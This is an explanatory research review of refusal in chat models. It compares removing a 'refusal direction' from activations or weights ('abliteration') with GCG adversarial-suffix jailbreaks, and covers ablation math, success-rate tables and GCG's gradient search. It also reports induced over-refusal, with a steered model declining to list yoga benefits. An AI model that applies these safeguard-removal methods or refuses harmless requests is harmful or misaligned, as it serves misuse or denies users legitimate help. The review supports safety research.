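# Why editing a model's activations switches off refusal more easily than searching for a prompt does

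## Two ways to change what a chat model does

Chat models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen answer most requests but refuse some, mostly requests for help doing harm. There are two ways to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. One is to change the input text. The other, which requires access to the model's internals, is to change the numbers the model computes as it turns the text into a reply.

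Editing a chat model's activations switches off refusal more easily than changing its prompt does. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models (models whose parameters anyone can download). In each they found a single direction in the internal state, the refusal direction, whose removal sharply cuts the rate of refusal. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) removed this direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat and also ran fairly short computer searches for text strings that would target the same direction. With the direction removed, the model gave harmful answers to 62% of harmful requests, by one classifier's count. None of the strings they found raised that rate above 4%.

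### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model takes text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. To produce a reply, the software picks a next token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model runs.

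The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The lookup table has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so a typed prompt can give the model only those vectors and none of the values between them.

From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the smaller open models. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this way of describing transformers, the family to which nearly all current language models belong. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Leaving out some normalisation steps, as Arditi and colleagues do, one layer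 computes

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ when the layer begins. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one position is an activation.

An example with two numbers per vector shows why an edit to this sum can reach every later layer. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 0), attention in the first layer adds (0, 2), and the MLP adds (1, −1). The activation that enters the second layer is then (2, 1). Adding (0, 3) to it makes it (2, 4). Every later layer takes its input from the running sum, so the extra 3 reaches all of them unless a later component cancels it by adding (0, −3). Real models use thousands of numbers per position, but the arithmetic is the same. Adding a fixed vector like this is called steering. Removing the refusal direction is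 a similar edit that subtracts from every activation the part that lies along that direction.

The attention formula includes only $x_1$ to $x_i$ because attention is causal, meaning that the computation at a position uses only that position and earlier ones. Text appended to a request therefore cannot change the activations at the request's own positions, only those at later positions. A person who edits activations can change both.

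### The chat template and refusal training

The application wraps the user's request in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn, then one marker after it to close that turn and another to open the assistant's. The exact tokens differ between model families. Some templates insert more, such as Qwen3's, which can put an empty reasoning block just before the answer.

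The fixed tokens between request and answer come after the whole request and before any of the reply, so causal attention lets the model draw on the full request there. Arditi and colleagues therefore took their refusal direction from activations in this region. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), an ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis, searched for a suffix that would reproduce the effect of steering in the same region, partly because these tokens are the same for every prompt.

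Template tokens also make it harder for a user to change the model's behavior through a prompt. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some earlier attack research had let the attacker control the text directly before the model's output, which makes an attack much easier. In a chat application, the user controls only the message, and any effect it has on the reply must pass through template tokens that the user cannot change.

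Refusal comes from training. A model trained only to predict internet text follows instructions badly and reproduces much of the unpleasant content in that text. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with answers, and commonly also by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge outputs and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. This further training produces both the helpful answers and the refusals, which often use stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Cakar and colleagues think the work on the refusal direction suggests that such training leaves the harmful knowledge in place and adds a feature that overrides it. If that is right, it is possible to switch off refusal by bypassing that feature, without teaching the model anything new.

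A jailbreak is any means of getting around a model's refusal. Early jailbreaks used social engineering. Carlini and colleagues describe users who told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying harmful language and needed examples of what a model should not say. Later attacks used an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an optimiser tunes to change the response. The suffix is usually gibberish to a reader. The best-known optimiser is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which swaps one token at a time and keeps the best swap it has tested.

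### The editor and the typist

Security researchers use "white-box access" to mean access to a model's weights and activations, and "black-box access" to mean being able only to send the model text and read its replies. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but normally only the developer has that access to a closed model.

The white-box editor can set any activation, at any layer and position, to any value. In the toy model with two numbers, the editor can choose (0.37, −5) as easily as (2, 1). The editor also need not repeat the edit on each run, because Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a direction from every activation is equivalent to changing the weights once. They could make this change to a model of 70 billion parameters for less than $5 of computing. The editor can also drop the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places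 ahead of the conversation. On Llama-2 7B, the weight edit succeeded on 22.6% of a standard set of harmful requests with the default system prompt and on 79.9% without it.

Someone with black-box access chooses the tokens in the prompt, and the model computes its activations from them. Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix can take roughly 10<sup>108</sup> forms, far too many for anyone to try. That number is still finite, while the space of possible activations is continuous, so most points in that space correspond to no suffix.

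GCG needs white-box access while it runs, because it uses the model's gradients (the rates at which small changes to the input would change the result) to decide which tokens to try, but it produces text that anyone can type. When GCG fails, it has therefore failed to find words that work despite using far more information than a typist has. In the comparison on Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt, however, GCG did better than the weight edit. Suffixes optimised separately for each request succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the edit. Those suffixes were optimised to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase, not to act on the refusal direction, and each needed its own search, whereas one edit served for all requests.

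### Two ways to count a success

All these percentages are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests on which an attack counts as having worked. The criteria for success vary, and changing them can move an attack's rate from near 100% to near 0%.

The method that takes less compute is a phrase metric, which checks the response against a list of typical refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it contains none of them. The stricter method uses a harm classifier, a second model that judges whether the response contains the harmful content the request asked for. The usual classifiers are Llama Guard and the one that comes with the HarmBench test set.

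Suppose a model has been trained to refuse requests for pancake recipes. Someone asks for one, with a suffix attached, and the model replies: "Pancakes! A round and golden food, and a favourite of many families." The phrase metric counts this as a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal phrase, but a classifier that looks for a recipe counts it as a failure. The phrase metric can also make the opposite error. It would count "I'm sorry your last batch stuck to the pan. Whisk two eggs into the flour…" as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry".

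The error is large in practice. Cakar and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B-Chat with no attack, and the phrase metric gave a success rate of 39% while the HarmBench classifier gave zero, presumably because the model was declining in words that the list did not contain. Their best suffix by the phrase metric scored 91%, close to the 98% for removing the refusal direction, so by that metric searching for a prompt works nearly as well as editing activations. On the HarmBench classifier, the same suffix scored 1% and the removal scored 62%. Akar used other models and a different search objective and found a smaller gap, with phrase scores roughly twice the classifier's.

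Classifiers can also disagree with each other. The two that Cakar and colleagues used gave scores of 54% and 62% to the same responses from the model with its refusal direction removed. That gap is tolerable when comparing 62% with 1%, but it would be serious when comparing attacks a few points apart. A phrase score alone is weak evidence that a model gave harmful help, though it is still fair evidence that the model stopped refusing in the usual words.

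### Why words might fail where an edit succeeds

If one direction controls refusal, a prompt that moves the model's activations along that direction should be enough to switch off refusal. Such prompts are hard to find for at least three possible reasons, which have quite different consequences.

A steered state may not be prompt-reachable, meaning that no prompt produces it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that steering almost surely gives the residual stream values that no sequence of real tokens produces. They conclude that an attack on activations does not by itself show that a chat user could do the same. But their proof concerns exact equality, and a prompt that produces a nearby state might have the same effect on the reply. Prompts and steering also seem to work differently even when both succeed. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026)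 reports that popular steering methods do not reproduce what a successful prompt does inside the model, and that edits whose strength varies from token to token come closer.

Or perhaps a suitable prompt exists and the search misses it. Carlini and colleagues tested this possibility on a different task. They first used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a small early model, emit a particular rare token. Then they ran two token searches of the time on the same problems, so they knew that each had a solution. The better search failed on nearly 90% of them. Both searches predate GCG, so the figure is weak evidence about present methods, but it does show that a search can fail even when a solution exists. If this is the explanation, the model will appear safe against prompts only until someone writes a better optimiser.

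A prompt may also produce the measured state without producing the intended behaviour. Experimenters measure only part of the internal state, such as the component along one direction, or the activations at four layers and a handful of template tokens. A suffix can bring those measurements to their targets while disturbing the rest of the state. Akar reports suffixes that matched the target activations closely and still failed to jailbreak the model. The suffix that scored 91% on the phrase metric and 1% on the classifier may be another case, since it came from a search that pushed down the refusal direction across all layers and positions. If so, a better optimiser would not help much, because it would still be optimising the wrong target.

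These answers can all be true. An exact match may be impossible, and a near match may be both hard to find and insufficient once found. The answers are also hard to tell apart, because a search that ends far from its target looks the same whether the target was unreachable or the search was poor. Separating them requires experiments that record the distance to the target state as well as the model's behaviour, preferably on a task where success is easy to judge. Akar's other task, making a model answer in German, meets that condition. The suffixes worked on 87% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model, which counts against any explanation that implies text can never imitate steering.

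## How one direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues run a chat model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get the refusal direction. This needs only the requests, with no training or examples of harmful answers. The harder parts are choosing where in the model to take the averages and showing that the resulting direction affects what the model does.

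### Finding the direction

For each model they used 128 harmful requests from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. At every layer $l$ and every template position $i$ between the request and the reply, they computed

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation on harmful requests and $\nu$ the mean on harmless ones. Take an example with two numbers per activation, and suppose the harmful mean is (2, 1) and the harmless mean is (0.8, −0.6). Their difference $r$ is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8), which keeps the direction and drops the size.

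Every combination of layer and position yields a candidate. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which makes 160 candidates, and the method keeps one. To compare them quickly, Arditi and colleagues did not generate whole replies. They looked at the probability $P$ that the reply's first token is one that usually opens a refusal, such as "I" in Gemma, and scored each request by the log-odds

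$$\log \frac{P}{1-P},$$

which is above zero when a refusal opening is more likely than not. They chose the vector whose removal gave the lowest average score on 32 further harmful requests, provided that it met some conditions. Adding the vector had to push the average score on harmless requests above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's next-token predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector from the last few might work merely by blocking the word "I".

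The chosen vectors came from layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2 7B, layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The procedure picks the candidate that best switches refusal off, so its success shows that such a direction exists, not that any difference of means would work. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof in this sense. They ran the final tests on requests they had not used to choose the vectors, so the results are not an artefact of the choice.

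### Adding the direction and removing it

To make a model refuse harmless requests, they add $r$ to the activations at the layer it came from, at every token position. In the example, this moves the harmless mean from (0.8, −0.6) to the harmful mean, (2, 1).

To stop a model refusing, they use directional ablation:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x).$$

The dot product $\hat{r}\cdot x$ measures how far the activation extends along the refusal direction. For $x$ = (2, 1) it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of that result with $\hat{r}$ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along the refusal direction, and the part of $x$ at right angles to it is unchanged. Ablation in a real model likewise removes only the part of the activation that lies along the refusal direction.

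Subtracting $r$ would also take (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), but the two edits differ on harmless requests. Ablation does not move the example's harmless mean, which has no component along $\hat{r}$, whereas subtraction sends it to (−0.4, −2.2), far from both means. Real models show the same pattern. On Llama-3 8B, the share of harmful requests that drew a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1% under both ablation at all layers and subtraction at a single layer. Arditi and colleagues also measured how badly each edited model predicted the original model's replies to harmless requests. This loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction.

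### The same edit in the weights

The permanent version of ablation, the weight edit, works on the matrices that write to the residual stream: the embedding table, then the output matrices of each attention part and each MLP. It replaces each such matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} W,$$

which strips the refusal direction from everything the matrix can write. If an MLP was about to add (1, 2) to the toy activation, the edited MLP adds (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along (0.6, 0.8).

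To see why this is equivalent to ablation, suppose the running sum $x$ has no component along $\hat{r}$, and the next part of the model adds $Wt$, where $t$ is that part's internal input. Ablating the new sum gives

$$(x + Wt) - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}(x + Wt) = x + (W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W)\,t,$$

because $\hat{r}^{\top}x = 0$. The right-hand side is what the edited weights produce. The edited embedding table ensures that the sum starts with no component along $\hat{r}$, so the equality holds at every later step. Users of open models call this edit abliteration, and free tools now carry it out automatically.

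### What the edits did to thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested the 13 chat models, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unedited models refused nearly all the requests, and ablation sharply cut refusals in every model. On Llama-3 8B, it reduced the share of replies that the classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled safe from 97% to 15%. Fine-tuning the same model, the conventional method, reduced that share to 8%, but it required a dataset of 243 harmful requests with harmful answers, which takes effort to build.

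Adding the direction caused refusals when tested on 100 harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because the information might be dangerous.

The edited models otherwise kept their abilities. Scores on general-knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic tests fell by less than one percentage point on average, although Qwen 7B lost about six points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA scores fell more consistently, by 1 to 6 points across the 13 models. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and common misconceptions, and refusal training may well affect how models answer them.

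Arditi and colleagues compared their method with prompt attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, using HarmBench's own classifier to judge the responses. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Both GCG columns use the default system prompt.

| Model | Weight edit, default system prompt | Weight edit, no system prompt | GCG, a suffix for each request | GCG, one suffix for many requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
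| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 75.5 |

Editing activations has little advantage over searching for a prompt when text can already jailbreak the model. On Qwen 7B, the edit succeeded on 79.2% of requests, and searching for a separate suffix for each request succeeded on 79.5%. A single suffix used for many requests reached 73.3%. Human-written jailbreak templates, a cruder attack, succeeded on 28.4% of requests to Qwen 7B but only 0.1% of requests to Llama-2 7B.

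On Llama-2, the edit works far better without the system prompt, but the table has no GCG figures for that condition. Comparing the edit's 79.9% without the prompt to GCG's 34.5% with it would overstate the edit's advantage, because part of the gap comes from dropping the prompt. With the prompt, per-request GCG outperforms the edit on all three Llama-2 models, and by more on the two larger ones than on the 7B.

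Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly than Qwen to system prompts in general, and the wording of its default prompt does not explain the difference between the families. That prompt contains explicit safety instructions and Qwen's does not, but giving it to the edited Qwen 7B lowered that model's rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 varied system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

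### How much the ablation touches

Removing a single direction takes away only one dimension out of thousands, but the intervention does so throughout the model. Arditi and colleagues apply it twice in each layer, once to the activation that enters the layer and once after attention, at every token position. For Llama-3 8B, a 50-token prompt and a 512-token reply would need about 36,000 such edits.

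The software also removes the refusal direction from the activations at each new token the model generates, so the model cannot start complying and then recover the refusal component a sentence later. A suffix doesn't give this control, because it affects the reply only through attention and the tokens the model has already written.

The number of layers edited can matter. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a narrow edit with the full one on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The narrow edit projected out the refusal direction at every position, but only at layer 16. Refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly accepted 17, though its responses to those 17 were redirections. The full edit, made to the weights and tested separately, took refusal from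 25% to zero. The starting rates differ, so the two tests are not a matched pair, and the work comes from one author at a small laboratory. Still, it is a clear case in which removing the right direction at one layer was not enough. Later layers can write the component back after a single projection, which could explain why refusal survived, though not why it increased.

Intervening at every layer is not always necessary, since subtracting the direction at one layer worked on Llama-3 8B. But the OLMo-3 result suggests that a prompt that lowered the refusal component at only one layer might have no useful effect, because it would reproduce only part of ablation.

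### What the experiments show about cause

In all 13 models, lowering the activations' component along $\hat{r}$ makes refusal rarer, and raising it makes refusal more common. This is stronger evidence that the models use $\hat{r}$ than showing that it separates harmful from harmless requests. Those requests differ in topic, tone and vocabulary, so many directions would separate their activations, whether or not the model uses them.

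Test scores changed little, so general damage to the model is a poor explanation of this. Nor is ablation just blocking stock phrases, since the edited Llama-3 8B repeated a standard refusal sentence when Arditi and colleagues asked it to. Random directions do not have the same effect. In Reblitz-Richardson's test on OLMo-3, projecting out five random directions, one at a time, did not change the decision on any request.

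Arditi and colleagues go further and call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The addition experiments support sufficiency, but the Llama-2 results are harder to reconcile with necessity. With its system prompt in place, the edited Llama-2 7B gave no harmful answer to more than three quarters of the HarmBench requests, even though the edit had removed the component along $\hat{r}$ from all its activations. Some of those failures may have been poor or evasive answers rather than refusals, but something other than that component must have kept the model from complying.

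The experiments also don't establish what the component represents. Ablation could stop the model from recognizing that a request is harmful, or it could stop the model from refusing a request it still recognizes as harmful. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a label for what the direction does, and acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, or nothing with a simple name.

A prompt can also lower the component along the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues found with one successful suffix in Qwen 1.8B. But lowering it at some positions is a much weaker condition than holding it at zero throughout.

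### More than one direction

Removing other directions can also stop refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Instead of averaging activations, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent. They trained it so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. The resulting directions jailbroke the models about as well as difference-of-means directions when ablated, and better on average when subtracted. They also lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average, so part of the side effect that Arditi and colleagues saw came from how they had estimated the direction.

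The same method can find whole regions of refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for a set of basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, at right angles to each other, such that every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

other than zero also works as a refusal direction. Such a region is a cone. In two dimensions, with basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither number is negative: it contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) but not (−1, 0). They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. The claim that every direction in a cone controls refusal holds only loosely at the upper end, because the weakest of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone worked less and less well as dimensions were added, especially in small models.

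Directions at right angles need not act independently. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of means and found that ablating either direction made the other appear less strongly in later layers. Removing a component at an early layer changes what the following layers compute, so they may write less of the other component. Two directions could therefore be successive stages of one mechanism.

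To rule that out, they introduced a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite vectors. They found several directions that came close to passing and still jailbroke the models far more often than random vectors did, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. When they ablated these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, each added direction raised the success rate, and sets of four or more did better than the single difference of means.

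These results are evidence against a single refusal direction, but not against the claim that the original direction causally affects refusal. The new directions pass the same kind of intervention test that the original one passed, and the original still works. The difference of means may, however, be only one of several directions that affect the same mechanism, so we can no longer conclude that it is the mechanism of refusal. The new directions may also be less separate than they appear. Wollschläger and colleagues produced the harmful target answers by ablating the difference of means, and they acknowledge that training every direction on the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

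### Different refusals, one control

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request requires a body, lacks necessary details, or calls for a lawyer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 such categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the directions were related but distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and near zero for some pairs.

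Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. As the strength increased, the models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and the trade-off was about the same for every direction. The directions differed mostly in the kind of refusal they produced. One taken from questions that treat the model as a person led to replies about being an AI, and one taken from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that steering with any of these directions acts as a single control over how much the models refuse.

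The highlighted refusal rates may make the directions look more alike than they are. At the chosen strengths, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, which leaves little room for differences to show. In one exception, the direction from incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rate, which was 50% on harmful requests and 47% on harmless ones. The rate without steering was 50% because the test set contained equal numbers of requests that each unsteered model had accepted and refused.

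The categories differed much more when their directions were removed. On a common pool of requests that the models had refused, ablating a direction from one category eliminated between 0% and 73.5% of refusals, and no more than 14.1% in Gemma. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 69.5% in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen. Averaging over many kinds of refusal seems to capture what they share, whereas a direction computed from a narrow set of requests also partly reflects their subject.

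Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features. Some features recurred across refusal types, but more appeared in only one or a few. They present their interventions as tests of whether the directions are relevant, not as proof that the directions mediate refusal. On that cautious reading, their paper doesn't overturn the original finding that one well-chosen direction removes most refusals, but it does narrow the finding to refusals on grounds of harm. Ablating a direction taken from safety refusals left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the other kinds of request.

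Researchers still disagree about how many directions are worth removing. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a 2026 comparison of refusal removal in newer and older open models, cites one group that got better results by ablating several directions and others whose evidence suggests that one dominant direction controls refusal. It notes that a model may represent refusal in many dimensions even if an attacker needs to remove only one.

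### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated what the direction represents. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the template in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations on these cases grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the second. Leaving out the template tokens after the request also lowered refusal of harmful requests, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3, which suggests that part of the decision forms at those tokens.

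They then computed one direction from each position, a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2, yet adding either one to the model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests. At the best layer in Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction led the model to refuse 94% of requests, and adding the refusal direction led it to refuse 100%.

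One experiment separated recognising harm from refusing by using a task in which the two call for opposite answers. After each request, the model had to say whether the prompt could cause harm, answering "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that came to see a harmless request as harmful should switch from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only became more inclined to refuse should still answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction produced the switch, and adding the refusal direction generally did not. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not change its judgement of harm.

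The refusal direction has more to do with producing a refusal than with recognizing harm, so removing it probably leaves a model that still registers the harm and answers anyway. This changes how to interpret the original experiments, but their causal claim still holds and becomes more specific. A prompt could then stop a refusal in two ways, by making a request look harmless or by interrupting the step from recognition to refusal. However, Zhao and colleagues defined their refusal direction by comparing refused with accepted requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless ones, so the two vectors need not be the same.

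Evidence about where the direction comes from is less consistent. Arditi and colleagues examined four base models, which have had no chat training, and found that harmful requests produced activations more aligned with the later chat model's refusal direction than harmless requests did. They concluded that safety training reuses an existing direction. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction from scratch in the base version of OLMo-3 and found that its cosine similarity with the chat version's was only 0.155. He concluded that post-training builds the refusal mechanism largely anew. Both measurements can be right, because a direction can separate harmful from harmless requests in a base model while making up only a small part of the total difference between them. The models also differ, so the disagreement may partly reflect how their developers trained them.

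### Whether it holds for other models

The 13 models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to models they did not test. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, appears to be an exception. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction in it whose removal stopped refusals of new requests while keeping the output coherent. Because the basic intervention failed in this model, the finding limits the causal claim, unlike the work on cones and categories. But it is only one negative result, and a better method of estimating the direction might work.

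Training may explain some of the variation. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that teaching a model to open its refusals in varied ways can spread refusal over more directions and make ablating a single direction less effective. If so, refusal may be easy to switch off in the older models partly because they often learned to decline in the same few words.

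## How token search works and where it goes wrong

A token search can test only a tiny share of the possible suffixes. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, allows roughly 10<sup>102</sup> suffixes of 20 tokens. Replacing just one token in a single suffix gives about 2.6 million variants. According to *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a full GCG run against one request tests about 256,000 suffixes, a tenth of that number. The result therefore depends heavily on which suffixes the search tests.

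Users could not type some of the token sequences in that count, because the tokenizer splits the decoded text differently and the model would receive different tokens from the ones the search chose. GCG normally discards candidates that change when they are decoded to text and tokenized again, as *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

### GCG in outline

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which searches for a suffix that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. GCG scores each suffix by how likely it makes an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. If the model refused pancake recipes, the target would be "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". Scoring against one complete answer would be too narrow, because many different answers would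 satisfy the request. Once the model has written an agreeable opening, it will probably continue in the same vein. The target restates the request because a suffix could make "Sure" likely just by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

The loss is the negative log-probability of the target opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s) = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t}),$$

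where $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y$ the target. The loss is zero if the model is certain to open with the target, and about 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred.

At each step GCG estimates what every possible single-token swap would do to this loss. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the embedding at suffix position $i$. For a candidate token $v$ with embedding $E_v$, the predicted change in loss is

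$$\Delta_{i,v} = g_i \cdot (E_v - E_{\text{current}}).$$

One backward pass through the model gives $g_i$ for all positions. Each token in the vocabulary then needs only a dot product at each position, so millions of predictions take little compute. GCG shortlists the tokens with the lowest predicted loss at each position, draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each new suffix to get its true loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. It then repeats the process from the new suffix. To find one suffix for many requests, it sums the losses and gradients over several requests.

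None of these parts was new, but the details mattered a good deal. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, used the same gradient but picked one position in advance and tested swaps only there, whereas GCG tests swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two on a test that required the model to output an exact string. With Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, they report that GCG succeeded on 88% of strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

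Token search uses the gradient only to propose swaps, then chooses between them by their true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this. It replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one that takes less compute, and keeps the exact test. An inexact gradient does little harm as long as some good tokens reach the shortlist, because the exact test can only choose from those.

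### Why the gradient misleads

A toy example with two numbers per embedding shows how good tokens can miss the shortlist. Suppose the current token sits at (0, 0) and the loss at any point $(x, y)$ is

$$(x-1)^2 + 4y^2,$$

so the current loss is 1. The gradient at (0, 0) is (−2, 0), meaning that the loss falls as $x$ increases and is momentarily flat in $y$. Three other tokens are available.

| Token's embedding | Predicted change in loss | Actual loss after the swap |
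|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | −6 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | −4 | 17 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | −1.6 | 0.2 |

The ranking puts the only helpful token last. The gradient is correct at (0, 0), but a swap jumps to the new token's position, where the slope is different. The token at (3, 0) is in the right direction but overshoots the minimum at $x = 1$. Swapping to the token at (2, 2) involves a large move in $y$, which raises the loss, although the slope at (0, 0) did not show this. With a shortlist of one, GCG would test only (3, 0) and then move to it, because it compares the tested candidates with each other and not with the current suffix.

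In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the dot product, which multiplies a swap's alignment with the downhill direction by the length of its step, so a long step in a poor direction can outrank a short step in a good one. In the toy example, (2, 2) lies 45 degrees off the downhill direction and (0.8, 0.2) only 14 degrees off, yet (2, 2) has the better score. Xu and colleagues first keep the best-aligned candidates and only then consider step length. That would remove (2, 2) but leave (3, 0) in first place, because (3, 0) lies exactly downhill.

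Overshooting needs a different correction. The error in the prediction grows with the distance between the two embeddings, so Li and colleagues add a penalty proportional to that distance. With a toy penalty of 4 per unit, the scores become 6 for (3, 0), about 7.3 for (2, 2) and about 1.7 for (0.8, 0.2). Lower scores are better, so the helpful token now comes first.

In real models, the ranking within the shortlist carries very little information. Li and colleagues compared predicted with actual loss changes for 640 samples and found a concordance of 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The distance penalty raised it to 0.285, which is still low.

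Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found much the same on a harmless task. They searched for text that strongly activates particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, such as one that responds to passages about magnets. Among the swaps that improved a prompt, tokens ranked high and low by the gradient were almost equally common. The gradient was still better than guessing, because the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks, and when they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient scores helped more often. But many useful tokens had poor scores, so a search that used only the shortlist would never have tried them.

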